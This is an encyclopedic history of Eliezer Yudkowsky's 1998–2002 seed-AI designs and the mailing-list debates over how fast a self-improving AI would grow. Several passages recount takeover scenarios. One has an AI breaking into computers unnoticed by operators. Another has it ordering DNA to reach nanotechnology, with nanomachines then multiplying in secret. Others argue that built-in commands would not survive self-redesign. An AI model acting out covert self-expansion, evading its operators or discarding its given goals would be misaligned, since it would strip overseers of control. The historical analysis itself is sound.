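# Yudkowsky's early seed-AI documents and their critics on the Extropians and SL4 lists, 1998–2002

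## The idea of a seed AI and the first design, 1998

A seed AI is a program that understands its own source code well enough to redesign itself, then uses the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term, and between 1998 and 2002 he published a series of long documents on how to build such a program and why people should hurry to do so. He expected the program to start out less intelligent than a human and become far more intelligent than one. Readers on two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued with him about whether such a program was feasible and how fast it would improve.

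In 1998 Yudkowsky was a teenager with no university post. The science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, describes him as self-taught and says he never attended college. Yudkowsky wrote for the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He had already announced two essays there in November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996), one of which proposed reaching the Singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life.

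The list had once admitted only paying members. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) learned from another subscriber that nobody had archived its early years, and he compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. In his April 1999 announcement *LIST: Singularitarians*, he reported complaints that there was too little discussion of what to do now, that there were too many weak posts, and that nobody in the discussion had the resources to act.

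The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4 to 6 February 2000, so when the design appeared in 1998, its first critics were on Extropians. The name SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how much they startle people new to them. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls that Yudkowsky split the list off from Extropians so that people could talk coherently about ideas at that level, especially AI with general intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, in February 2002, that the list usually favoured advanced topics over rehashing the basics.

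### From the intelligence explosion to the seed AI

The core of the idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Helm, who later wrote about the risks of AI, cite his papers from 1959, 1965 and 1970 for it.

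Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in a 1993 essay and called the event the Singularity. He emphasized that once greater-than-human minds drive events, the models people use to forecast the future stop working. He also thought the Singularity could come about in several ways, including through computer networks and improved human brains. Yudkowsky kept the word but gave it a plainer sense. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defines it as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AI was the best of the possible routes.

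Good's machine is already better than any human engineer when it begins to design its successor, but Yudkowsky's is "initially dumber than human". He therefore had to explain how a program that could not match its makers would improve on their work.

The fullest short definition dates from November 1999. Rob Harris, a member of the Extropians list, had dismissed talk of a seed AI turning on humanity and compared the idea to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* as the inventor of the term. A seed AI, he wrote, understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the overall arrangement of parts through which it thinks. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or can create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology,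 the construction of machines at the scale of molecules. Nanotechnology is an odd stopping point, since an AI that could manufacture at that scale could also build itself more hardware. The definition requires self-awareness only in the sense that the program has a model of itself, and makes no claim about conscious experience.

### EURISKO as precedent

Yudkowsky could point to one existing program, EURISKO, which the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if a design does well, try a more extreme version of it". EURISKO applied these rules to the concepts of a domain, tried out the resulting variations, and kept track of which rules had led to good results. Because Lenat stored the heuristics in the same format as the concepts, the program could also apply heuristics to other heuristics, and so improve the rules it used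 to make improvements.

*The Plan to Singularity* calls EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI "or, for that matter, of any AI". Yudkowsky judged whether a program was promising by whether it had done at least one thing that no human had done, and he credited EURISKO with doing so in areas from game-playing to computer chip design. Its most famous result was winning a championship in a wargame about fleets of spaceships.

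This was a thin foundation. A LessWrong post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), complained that Lenat had never released the source code and that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed the results in almost thirty years. After half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers, the author still could not tell what the program's main loop looked like. In August 1999, eleven months after publishing his first design, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: EURISKO article obtained* that he still had to finish reading the EURISKO articles he now had.

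A limitation Yudkowsky saw in EURISKO shaped his design. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) identifies the program's "great acknowledged lack" as the ability to program new domains. A person had to define ships, weapons and battles for EURISKO before it could search for a good fleet. Better heuristics would improve its search but would not give it a new domain. Yudkowsky took this as historical evidence of where a self-improving program would get stuck. To go further, a program would have to write for itself the kind of groundwork that Lenat had written for EURISKO.

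### "Coding a Transhuman AI"

On the evening of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky announced a web document to the Extropians list in a post titled *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The document was 210K long, or about 35,000 words, and he described it as about half complete. One of its joke titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps"; a "Power" is a superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. He had put up a temporary version in time for the Singularity Colloquium, an online discussion of Vinge's idea. In the announcement, Yudkowsky credited Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, who had challenged the assumption that human-level AI would lead straight to AI far above that level. Yudkowsky had begun to write down the properties of a self-improving AI that bore on the answer, and at about three in the morning he realised that they needed their own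 page.

An hour after that message, Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Singularity Analysis*, announced a companion piece of about 65K with conclusions drawn from the design. He summarised the design there and again in *The Plan to Singularity*. This account relies on those summaries and the announcement's table of contents instead of the 1998 text. They condense it heavily, and the *Plan* adds some later thinking.

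The contents list starts with allowable methods, seed AIs, and "grounding", the problem of connecting a program's symbols to the things they are about. Next comes the architecture, including modules for particular subjects, memory, self-awareness and goals. Yudkowsky then shows the imagined AI at work in a long sample thought with its own table of contents. A chapter on "The AI Advantage" covers the benefit of joining human-style thinking to a computer's speed at routine calculation. The closing entries include the heading "No Asimov Laws" and compilers that work on themselves.

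Yudkowsky's design builds the AI from "domdules" (domain modules), each of which equips it to think about a single subject. In the *Plan* he rejects the hope that a few simple principles, plus a great deal of hardware or knowledge, will produce a mind. He argues that the founders of AI adopted such theories because their computers could not have run anything richer. He modelled his approach on the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who explained how the brain turns a flat image into a three-dimensional scene through intermediate layers of description. A passage from the 1998 document, which Emlyn O'Regan quoted on the list in June 1999, describes these layers as an ordered extraction of higher and higher features, achieved with "a lot of computer code". Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, crediting Marr with having invented domdules in advance.

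O'Regan had also asked what sort of world the AI would live in, a simple simulated space or something closer to ours. Yudkowsky answered that it needed neither, because code was already its native environment and a richer one. He used the same idea to argue that a seed AI that began below the human level, and was poor at most things, could still improve itself if it was unusually good at programming.

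He called the module that would supply this ability the "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex. Human programmers have no such module, so they read code line by line and reason about what it ought to do. Yudkowsky compared them to a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. In the *Plan*, the codic cortex is the domdule for source code. By May 2000, just after announcing a rewritten version of the design, he had narrowed the idea. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) insists that it sees code and does not write it. It might register that a line fails to check for an empty pointer, much as the eye registers an edge, before any thought about whether the omission matters. He suggested that one way to build such a perception was to simulate each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones. Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov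 in 1997, did not qualify as having a chess cortex, because it examined individual boards and extracted no features from the search as a whole.

### The four steps in a small repair

A domdule lets the AI Represent, Notice, Understand and Invent (RNUI) in its domain. An example, not one of Yudkowsky's, shows how these four abilities work together. Suppose a seed AI contains a routine that takes two lists of 10,000 entries and reports which entries in the first are also in the second. For each entry in the first list, the routine searches the second from the top, so it makes 100 million comparisons in the worst case.

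In Yudkowsky's sense, an AI represents something when it has data structures that mirror that thing's low-level elements. The AI holds the routine as an arrangement of loops, variables and comparisons, with a trace of what each one does when it runs. It notices things through "codelets", small pieces of program that attach simple facts to that structure. One codelet records that the inner comparison ran 100 million times, and another records that the second list never changed during that time.

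Understanding adds the routine's purpose to the AI's picture of it, by connecting the facts to the goal system and to the modules for causes and similarities. The AI now understands that the routine tests membership, that the order of the second list doesn't affect the answer, and that the repeated reading causes the delay. Inventing works in the opposite direction, from a goal to a design that fulfils it. The goal here is to test membership without rereading the list, and the AI arrives at a hash table, in which a program can find an entry in about one step. Building the table takes about 10,000 steps and consulting it another 10,000, so 20,000 steps replace 100 million. The AI runs both versions on the same inputs, checks that they agree, and installs the faster one.

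The routine now takes one five-thousandth of the steps, but the AI as a whole gains much less. If the routine had used 60 per cent of the AI's running time, the AI would now run about two and a half times as fast, because the repair does not speed up the other 40 per cent. The repair is also only an optimisation, and Yudkowsky's definition also requires changes of architecture, such as a new domdule for a subject that the programmers had not covered. The four steps help less with those changes, because they only list abilities that the AI must have. "Invent" is the hardest part of programming, getting from a purpose to code that achieves it, and the summaries give no procedure for it.

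### World-model and goals

The domdules come together in the world-model. Yudkowsky wanted skills to carry over from one subject to another, so that an AI that had learned to look for anomalies could, after a little experience, look for them in a company's cash flow. He did not expect this to be easy. He thought that in the first version of Chrystalyn, a simpler system he planned as a forerunner, two domdules might work together only if whoever wrote one had known about the other. In the 1998 design, the full AI, which he named Elisson, had to alter itself, learn new domains independently, fit new representations into the whole, and adjust automatically when its architecture changed. Chrystalyn was to do without these features.

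The goal system was the strangest part. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to give the AI a final purpose. It would act on "Interim" goals until it was intelligent enough to know what was truly worth doing, if anything was. *Singularity Analysis* deals with the worry that nothing is worth doing by saying that this possibility cancels out of the calculation. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has real value, and *V(a)* the value of an action *a* if so. If nothing has value, every action scores zero, and the expected value of *a* is

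*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V(a)*.

As long as *p* is above zero, changing it rescales every option equally and does not affect which action is best. The AI may as well act as though something matters. This argument does not establish what *V* is, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea. He accepted that the ultimate good might mean breaking humanity down for spare atoms.

The heading "No Asimov Laws" follows from the same view. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey built-in commands, and Yudkowsky thought that such commands would not last in a mind that kept rebuilding itself. He expected goals with reasons behind them to prevail over arbitrary ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this became certain beyond some level of intelligence, at least for any seed AI that humans could design. The argument depends on his premise that "questions of morality are questions of truth",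 which a sufficiently intelligent machine could settle like any question of fact. Without that premise, a program has no evident reason to give up its original goals.

All of this was only a design on paper. When O'Regan asked Yudkowsky in June 1999 whether he had started to build the AI, Yudkowsky said he was still thinking about how to get the hardware and volunteers, and was working on a programming language that people might eventually use to write it. The *Plan* describes Chrystalyn as "simply an idea", treats Elisson the same way, and allows at least a month of thought to turn such an idea into a design.

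## The dispute over how fast self-improvement would go, 1998–2001

Max More accepted that human-level AI would come, but he found it "doubtful" that drastically superintelligent thinkers would follow immediately. In his comment for the Singularity Colloquium, he allowed that speeding up a human-level mind would be easy, but argued that such a mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get the cooperation of slower people. He added that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not yet worked out how to make anybody much smarter. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

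Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised in the colloquium, and the first part of *Singularity Analysis* is his answer to it.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

The answer relates power, efficiency and intelligence. Power means raw computing power, and efficiency means how much intelligence a program gets from a given amount of it, so the two together determine how intelligent the AI is. A smarter AI is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency. Power stays roughly constant in the short term, because hardware takes months to improve and the AI cannot speed that up until it is smart enough to advance the technology itself. The outcome therefore depends on the feedback loop between intelligence and efficiency.

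If efficiency barely rises with intelligence, the loop dies out and the AI has reached a bottleneck. If it rises steeply enough, each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce an equal or larger gain in intelligence, or at least enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky called the start of this stretch the Transcend Point. He placed a Singularity Point further up, where the AI also starts to increase its power by designing better hardware.

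He gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how much the two cases differ. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of intelligence. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20. If each adds 1.1 times as much as the one before, ten rounds add about 159 points and twenty rounds about 573. The ratio could also change. If it starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.05 every round, the gains grow at first and then shrink, and the total stops just short of 94. An AI could therefore pass a Transcend Point and still stall later. The example leaves out how long each round takes, which became the main point of contention.

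Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to come below the human level. An AI that does not understand its own architecture can only make its existing routines faster, and he thought EURISKO had got stuck at about that point. Once an AI understood its architecture, it could give itself new abilities, and he guessed, with "no great force", that no serious obstacle would remain. A program that matched people in conscious thought would already be well ahead of them overall, because it would also have a computer's speed at routine calculation. He imagined a Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and search a million moves in a fraction of a second.

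Yudkowsky then strengthened More's case by suggesting that all humans have roughly the same intelligence perhaps because every mind runs into a bottleneck at that level. His own principle, Algernon's Law, also supported More's case. It held that if a simple change could make people much smarter without a drawback, evolution would already have made it. He replied that a gene-directed process much less intelligent than people wires their brains, and that its limits need not apply to a mind that redesigns itself. He added that extra neurons for a particular ability make a person noticeably better at it, though he based this on his own observations and admitted that it would be hard to prove. Brains stay the size they are, he argued, because neurons use so much energy.

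This removes one reason to expect a stall at the human level but doesn't show that there will be no stall. Yudkowsky wrote twice that More could be right, and described how a stall might happen. If human programmers wrote efficient code, a seed AI might reach human-level ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. It would then have no spare computing power to grow into and might be no better at optimising than its makers, so it could stay at that level for years, through two or three more doublings of hardware. He put the upper limit at ten years but did not derive the figure.

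In the opposite case, the first seed AI uses hardware so inefficiently that it needs a hundred times the brain's computing power to work. Once it learned to match the brain's efficiency, it would need only 1 per cent of the machine to maintain its earlier intelligence and could use the rest for growth. Overall, he predicted a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below the human level and pass it rapidly.

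### Hanson's objections from history

The economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, replied the next day. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, if not from analogy with other cases in which intelligence had grown. He argued that people had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, and that they try the easiest big improvements first, so the next ones are harder, which counteracts the gain in ability. He also argued that the whole world economy improves together and no creature improves alone. Since big, easy wins are very rare and most growth comes from many small improvements, he asked why an isolated program should find a long stream of big wins in its own architecture.

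Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work," but he also argued from history. He described evolution as long periods of stability broken by leaps, such as the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw the same breakthroughs and bottlenecks in AI, where a few big successes, including EURISKO, neural networks and Marr's theory of vision, stood out among many failures.

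Hanson (1998) objected in *Singularity* that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky wrote them down in about a sentence each, but he also put general relativity into two sentences and remarked that understanding them takes years. This reply concedes a good deal to Hanson, since much of what a student learns in those years is the smaller results that the two sentences depend on. Hanson had denied only that big wins are common, and Yudkowsky's list of five from the whole history of AI hardly shows that they are.

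Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Lenat had learned from writing EURISKO. Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* gives, in its abstract, the first major finding of AI as that a program must know a great deal about the world to perform a complex task well. Hanson took the lesson to be that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky answered. Cyc had failed all its major goals, he wrote, so Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed with many small ones. But he also blamed Cyc's failure on the form in which it stored knowledge, a network of linked concepts. If that was the fault, Cyc's failure is weak evidence about whether progress depends on many small pieces.

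Yudkowsky replied to the claim that growth is social by arguing that no existing case had the structure of a seed AI. Evolution improves humans, which he wrote as "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI would be "C" being optimised by "C". Hanson answered that cultures are fully self-enhancing, because they change themselves by choosing what to teach the young. Hanson's argument was stronger on this point, because people use writing, schools and science to improve those same things.

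Yudkowsky's distinction was clearer when the argument resumed in December 1998. Hanson had pointed out that average IQ scores had risen for a century and engineers had ever better design tools, yet neither IQ nor Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had accelerated. In the reply that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky says that higher IQ does not improve evolution and faster chips do not improve brains, so neither gain improves whatever produced it. Hanson called this a theory of a "magic something else" that no ordinary measure of intelligence captures and that has not improved in eons. People cannot redesign their own brains, so Yudkowsky had identified something that a seed AI would be the first to do, but he had not shown that this human limitation was what had kept growth steady until then.

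Hanson's last historical argument was that such breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth without causing a sudden jump in its level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. History therefore gave no support to "AI gods in a few weeks", he argued, though he did expect faster growth eventually. The abstract of a June 1998 paper, which he lists in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, suggests that the world economy may switch to a fast mode in roughly another century and a half.

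Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made the Cro-Magnons smarter, and that they had then used their intelligence to expand their culture and numbers, but never to increase that intelligence. For a seed AI he wrote the equation *y*′ = *P*(*y*), in which the rate of progress depends on the level the AI has already reached. This explains why the Cro-Magnons might be a poor guide, but the equation can't be used to forecast anything until *P* is specified. Yudkowsky said he wasn't using it that way. He called it only "an analogy showing the flaws of other analogies" and said he would bet everything he owned that an AI would not follow it. He based his forecast on imagining how his own design would run.

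### Vinge's ranking

Hanson had meanwhile been trying to get Vinge to explain his views on timing. Vinge replied on 16 September in a message that Hanson posted for him. He ranked the possible outcomes, though he said that betting on them was foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which many small parts work together across a network. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Amplifying human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual joining of people and machines into one global organism, which he expected to be gentle.

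Vinge thought the two most likely outcomes were the most abrupt one and the one in which nothing happens, but he gave no argument for this ranking. The scenario he favoured was a network growing into intelligence, which is quite different from a single program rewriting itself. Hanson gave up, writing "Uncle," and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

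### Looking for a model

The next day Hanson turned back to Yudkowsky, who seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Hanson listed ten processes, among them the growth of cities and the domestication of animals, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. If he accepted none, Hanson asked him to state his theory concisely. Yudkowsky hypothesized that an AI would move very fast from about five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. He said the reasons for believing this were accessible only through technical knowledge. In another message titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) answered that a technical argument would have to make "rapidly", "short time" and "self-sustaining" more precise.

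Yudkowsky's next argument was positive feedback, which he said makes even a smooth curve steep or flat. The world had had positive feedback for a long time without a break in its history, replied Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*. Later that day Hanson wrote out the model himself, with *P* for power, *O* for optimisation (the speed and size of the code) and *I* for intelligence. Three functions, *A*, *B* and *C*, gave the rate at which the AI could raise each of them if it worked on nothing else. "Exactly," Yudkowsky answered. Holding *P* and *O* constant, he defined the growth of intelligence as a series of gains:

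gain 1 = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*)

gain 2 = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I* + gain 1)

gain 3 = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I* + gain 1 + gain 2)

The result is a bottleneck if the total is small and a breakthrough if it is large. Hanson had already complained that this account lists a breakthrough as possible without arguing that it is plausible. Yudkowsky now argued that for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y*′ = *f*(*y*) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", though two weeks earlier he had refused to project anything from an equation of this form.

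The claim is mathematically wrong. If *y*′ = 0.02*y*, with time in years, then *y* grows by about 2 per cent a year for ever and doubles every 35 years, which is neither flat nor sharp. Yudkowsky's message uses an equation of this type for ordinary technological progress. He thought *y*′ = *e*^*y* was more realistic once technology could raise intelligence, and its solution does reach infinity in a finite time. But Hanson pointed out that the general form is *y*′ = *a* × *e*^(*b*(*y* + *c*)), and that substantial growth could still take centuries, depending on the constants. If *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *y* starts at zero, then with *a* at 0.01 per year, *y* reaches only 0.69 after fifty years and goes to infinity after a hundred. With *a* at 0.001, *y* takes a thousand years to reach infinity.

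The exchange became more productive on 25 September, when Hanson described an AI working through a list of ideas, each of which either fails or makes the AI 10 per cent better. A better AI can test and carry out each idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it later has to go through more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than its problems get harder.

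"Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Yudkowsky wrote. An example with invented numbers shows how the pace of self-improvement depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes a month and each one makes the AI 10 per cent faster. If each also makes the next 20 per cent harder to find, the tenth takes more than two months and the fiftieth about six years. If each makes the next 10 per cent harder, the two effects cancel, and the AI gets 10 per cent faster every month indefinitely. At 5 per cent, the intervals shrink so quickly that the endless series of improvements takes only 22 months in total. At 9 per cent, it takes about nine years.

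Yudkowsky accepted that ideas would run out at any fixed level of intelligence. He compared the AI to a ladder climber whose arms grow longer with each rung. If the climber cannot reach the next rung in the first few tries, waiting will not help much, but if each rung brings the next within reach, the climber goes to the top. In a message forwarded on 1 October under the title *[Fwd: AI big wins]*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that each jump in intelligence lets the AI draw up a new list of ideas, and that this interaction between the list and the thinker can produce explosive growth. Hanson replied that many other growth processes also renew and re-rank their lists, and that this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential. He agreed that such growth was always possible, but he wanted an argument that this case would be different.

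Yudkowsky thought a run of the AI would either exhaust its potential in a few hours at most or bog down for centuries. Computers and brains differ so much in speed, he argued, that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if a major jump looked slow and steady to people. In his view, human societies advance at an even pace because they mix many ordinary minds with occasional geniuses, whereas an AI would be more like a society in which every physicist is a Newton and then every physicist becomes an Einstein.

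If the pace depends only on software, this is a reasonable guess, since only a narrow range of the many possible speeds would look gradual to people. The guess is weaker if the AI has to wait for people, experiments or new hardware, which operate on human timescales. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this when he told Hanson at the outset that slow improvement could come from human intervention or added power.

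### Brown and Sandberg

Another subscriber, Billy Brown (1998), argued in *RE: Challenge of Design Complexity* that an AI that raises its own IQ by 1 per cent learns nothing about how hard the next 1 per cent will be. It might be 10 per cent harder, half a per cent harder or no harder at all, and the only way to find out is to try. Hanson replied that he had been saying the same thing, and that people who foresaw an explosion assumed that the task of becoming 1 per cent smarter "stays equally hard" as the engineer gets smarter.

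They drew different conclusions from it. Brown expected work on any single ability to run into diminishing returns, but he believed that research on many fronts had recently made societies more capable faster than their problems got harder. He wrote the rate of progress as

(*R* × *P* × *I*) / (*T* × *C*),

where *R* is the resources each researcher has, *P* the number of researchers, *I* their average intelligence, *T* the level of technology and *C* the cost of communicating. Raising *I* would speed everything up. But *T* is in the denominator, so progress slows as technology advances, and if *I* and *T* both double the gain disappears. Hanson's objection therefore survives inside Brown's own formula. Hanson thought Brown had put *T* in upside down, asked what recent history showed the trend, and suggested testing the claims in a specific mathematical model.

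In January 1999 Brown predicted that the first self-enhancing AI to avoid a bottleneck would go from just above human level to superintelligence in days at most. Within hours it would then invent nanotechnology and build it with somebody's automated laboratory equipment. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and fellow transhumanist, wrote in *Re: Paths to Uploading* (1999) that this sounded like "a Hollywood meme". He asked why it would take days rather than milliseconds or centuries.

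A day later Sandberg made Brown's question about difficulty more precise. If it takes effort *E* to make an AI with an IQ of *X*, does an IQ of 2*X* take 0.5*E*, *E*, 2*E* or *E*²? Sandberg wrote that an AI could be very fast but would not necessarily be. If development becomes quadratically harder, the AI will progress more and more slowly even if it does nothing else. The first human-level AI might also run more slowly than a person, in which case people would still build its successor faster. And a program that had spent its whole existence on its own code would have to teach itself to break into other computers, and then to be an engineer, without any system operator noticing.

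Brown answered that the scenario was not inevitable or even the most likely outcome, and gave six conditions for it. One was that no program able to write software as well as a person would appear until hardware much faster than the human mind existed. On that hardware, the program could do years of programming in hours or minutes. Another was that greater intelligence should not need an extraordinary increase in computing power, though doubling an IQ might take 2, 10 or even 100 times the speed. This second condition concerns the hardware needed to run a smarter mind, whereas Sandberg had asked how much work it takes to design one. Fast hardware would shorten that work, but by how much depends on the answer to his question.

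In February Brown addressed Hanson's point about easy wins. Brown argued that when one approach stops producing gains, somebody in a large population eventually sees the problem in different terms and a new run of easy improvements begins. That describes human research well, but it depends on a population, which supports Hanson's view that growth is social. In the passage Brown was answering, Yudkowsky had based his own case on the belief that, around the human level, a very slight increase in intelligence is enough to overcome most major bottlenecks. He assumed that this held at all higher levels too, "for lack of a better-supported alternative".

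### Hard takeoff in 2001

In May 2001 Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the Extropians list that a significant faction regarded a slow Singularity as silly. Spike Jones, a regular on the list, asked whether a seed AI built that year would have enough hardware for anything but a slow one. Yudkowsky replied that the computers on the internet would probably be either sufficient for a hard takeoff or too weak for the AI to do anything but "hum around" without affecting society. If they were sufficient, he suggested, an AI that worked out how proteins fold could order custom DNA by courier and have nanotechnology in three or four days.

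Yudkowsky's 2001 answer repeats the argument about coincidence and applies it to hardware. In 1998 he had described a middle case, in which an AI has just enough computing power to match a person and stays at that level for years. Such an AI would still affect society. In 2001 he leaves this case out and gives no new reason to think it unlikely.

Jones was still thinking about the matter in December, when a remark of Yudkowsky's about people "in denial" of the hard-takeoff model stayed on his mind for over a week. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) proposed that the list consider the alternatives and, if possible, derive equations for them. He suspected that the growth equation might contain an unknown term, which nobody had noticed because it had always been zero at the growth rates seen so far. For example, a misguided AI might try to halt or reverse the growth of other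 AIs, just as some people wish to turn back the advance of knowledge. The result could be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real one.

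## The plan, the 2010 target and the doubts about feasibility, 1999–2002

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced "The Plan to Singularity", a 403K web document that described how to get from existing software to a superintelligence and estimated what it would cost to get started. He gave 2010 as the target date if work began soon.

Yudkowsky set the 2010 target because he wanted a superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, through war. He gave 2010 as the probable deadline for this, not the most likely date for success, and would have preferred 2005. To move that fast, he wanted AI to grow as the Web had, with a small group supplying the core and a whole industry filling in the rest. He argued that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding.

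### From a programming language to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky worked out the plan backwards from its last stage, the seed AI he had designed in 1998, by looking for easier programs that would lead up to it. On 28 April 1999 he noted that he might be able to map the full path.

The first step in the plan was Flare, a new programming language. Flare programs and their data would both be written in XML, a text format that puts each item between labelled tags. A programmer can add a tag to an XML item without changing its existing contents, so a line of Flare that divides one number by another could include, for example, a note that the second must never be zero. Yudkowsky thought this suited AI because people also think by attaching facts to things. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no final design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", meaning the promotion of software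 that does not exist.

Alongside Flare, volunteers would develop Aicore, an open-source framework for programs that reason, built from the domdules of the 1998 design. Its first version was Chrystalyn. Aicore would find bugs and make software cheaper to write. Yudkowsky did not want to sell it as a replacement for human experts, a promise he thought had ruined earlier AI ventures. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of US capital spending, so companies would have good reason to adopt and improve Aicore. Later versions would exchange learned heuristics through a "Planetary AI Pool". Yudkowsky had a worry much like Hanson's, that the pool might collect all the "easy wins" in its first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen.

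After a few years, this work would lead to a self-optimizing compiler, an idea Yudkowsky took from another list member, Dan Clemmensen. An ordinary compiler translates source code into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. This one would translate in both directions and understand what it was translating. The AI could then read any part of its own program and rewrite it to run faster. Yudkowsky expected the result to be a superbly optimized program with perhaps a few new tricks, but no entirely new design. The compiler would therefore leave the AI at about the point where he thought EURISKO had got stuck.

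Elisson, the seed AI itself, was supposed to get past that point. Its programmers would take the best version of Aicore, explain all of it to the AI, from the code to the reasoning behind the design, and give the AI the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky called the creation of a mind the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence, yet he also wrote that full self-understanding was "only a short step" from self-invention. He argued in one sentence that a search through all possible designs would find improvements in theory, so a mind that understood searching should be able to find them in practice. But there are about 10^30 different programs just 100 bits long, the length of a dozen typed characters, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. The AI would have to know which tiny fraction was worth testing, and Yudkowsky did not explain how it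 would know.

Once Elisson looked promising, the team would run it on its own machines, spend a couple of million dollars renting a supercomputer for a few days, or wait for better hardware. Yudkowsky also wanted a nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He assumed the superintelligence would be benevolent and expected it to get from there to full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, though he added that he was no expert and could be "totally off base". Tiny machines would then multiply in secret, probably for a few hours, until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons. After that, he wrote, the 150,000 deaths a day worldwide would stop.

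### The timetable

Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare to volunteers within six months to a year and to have a version stable enough for AI work within one to two years. He expected Chrystalyn to do something impressive two to three years after he handed Flare over to other programmers, and a version fit for business to take another year. He did not expect many users for at least four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. If the AI gold rush began on time, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six". He warned that all the development times were "wild guesses" and more likely to grow than shrink.

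The first four years are the sum of estimates for separate tasks, while the other six are what remained of the decade. Yudkowsky declined to schedule anything beyond the first versions of Flare and Aicore because he thought any such schedule would need almost complete revision. The compiler and Elisson, the hardest parts of the plan, therefore had a deadline but no estimate of how long they would take.

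In March 2000, during a dispute about outlawing AI, Dan Fabulich pointed out on the Extropians list that the plan started with a better programming language and a really good debugger, and asked whether anyone was going to outlaw debuggers.

### A private team

The plan had called for a nonprofit organisation, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. Much of the plan then became obsolete. In a note added at the top, Yudkowsky said that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not currently intend to work by open source, and that the whole timeline had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team. The old strategy became a fallback. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. So he no longer believed that a mind was too big a job for any one project,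 a change based only on theory, since nobody had started to build the AI.

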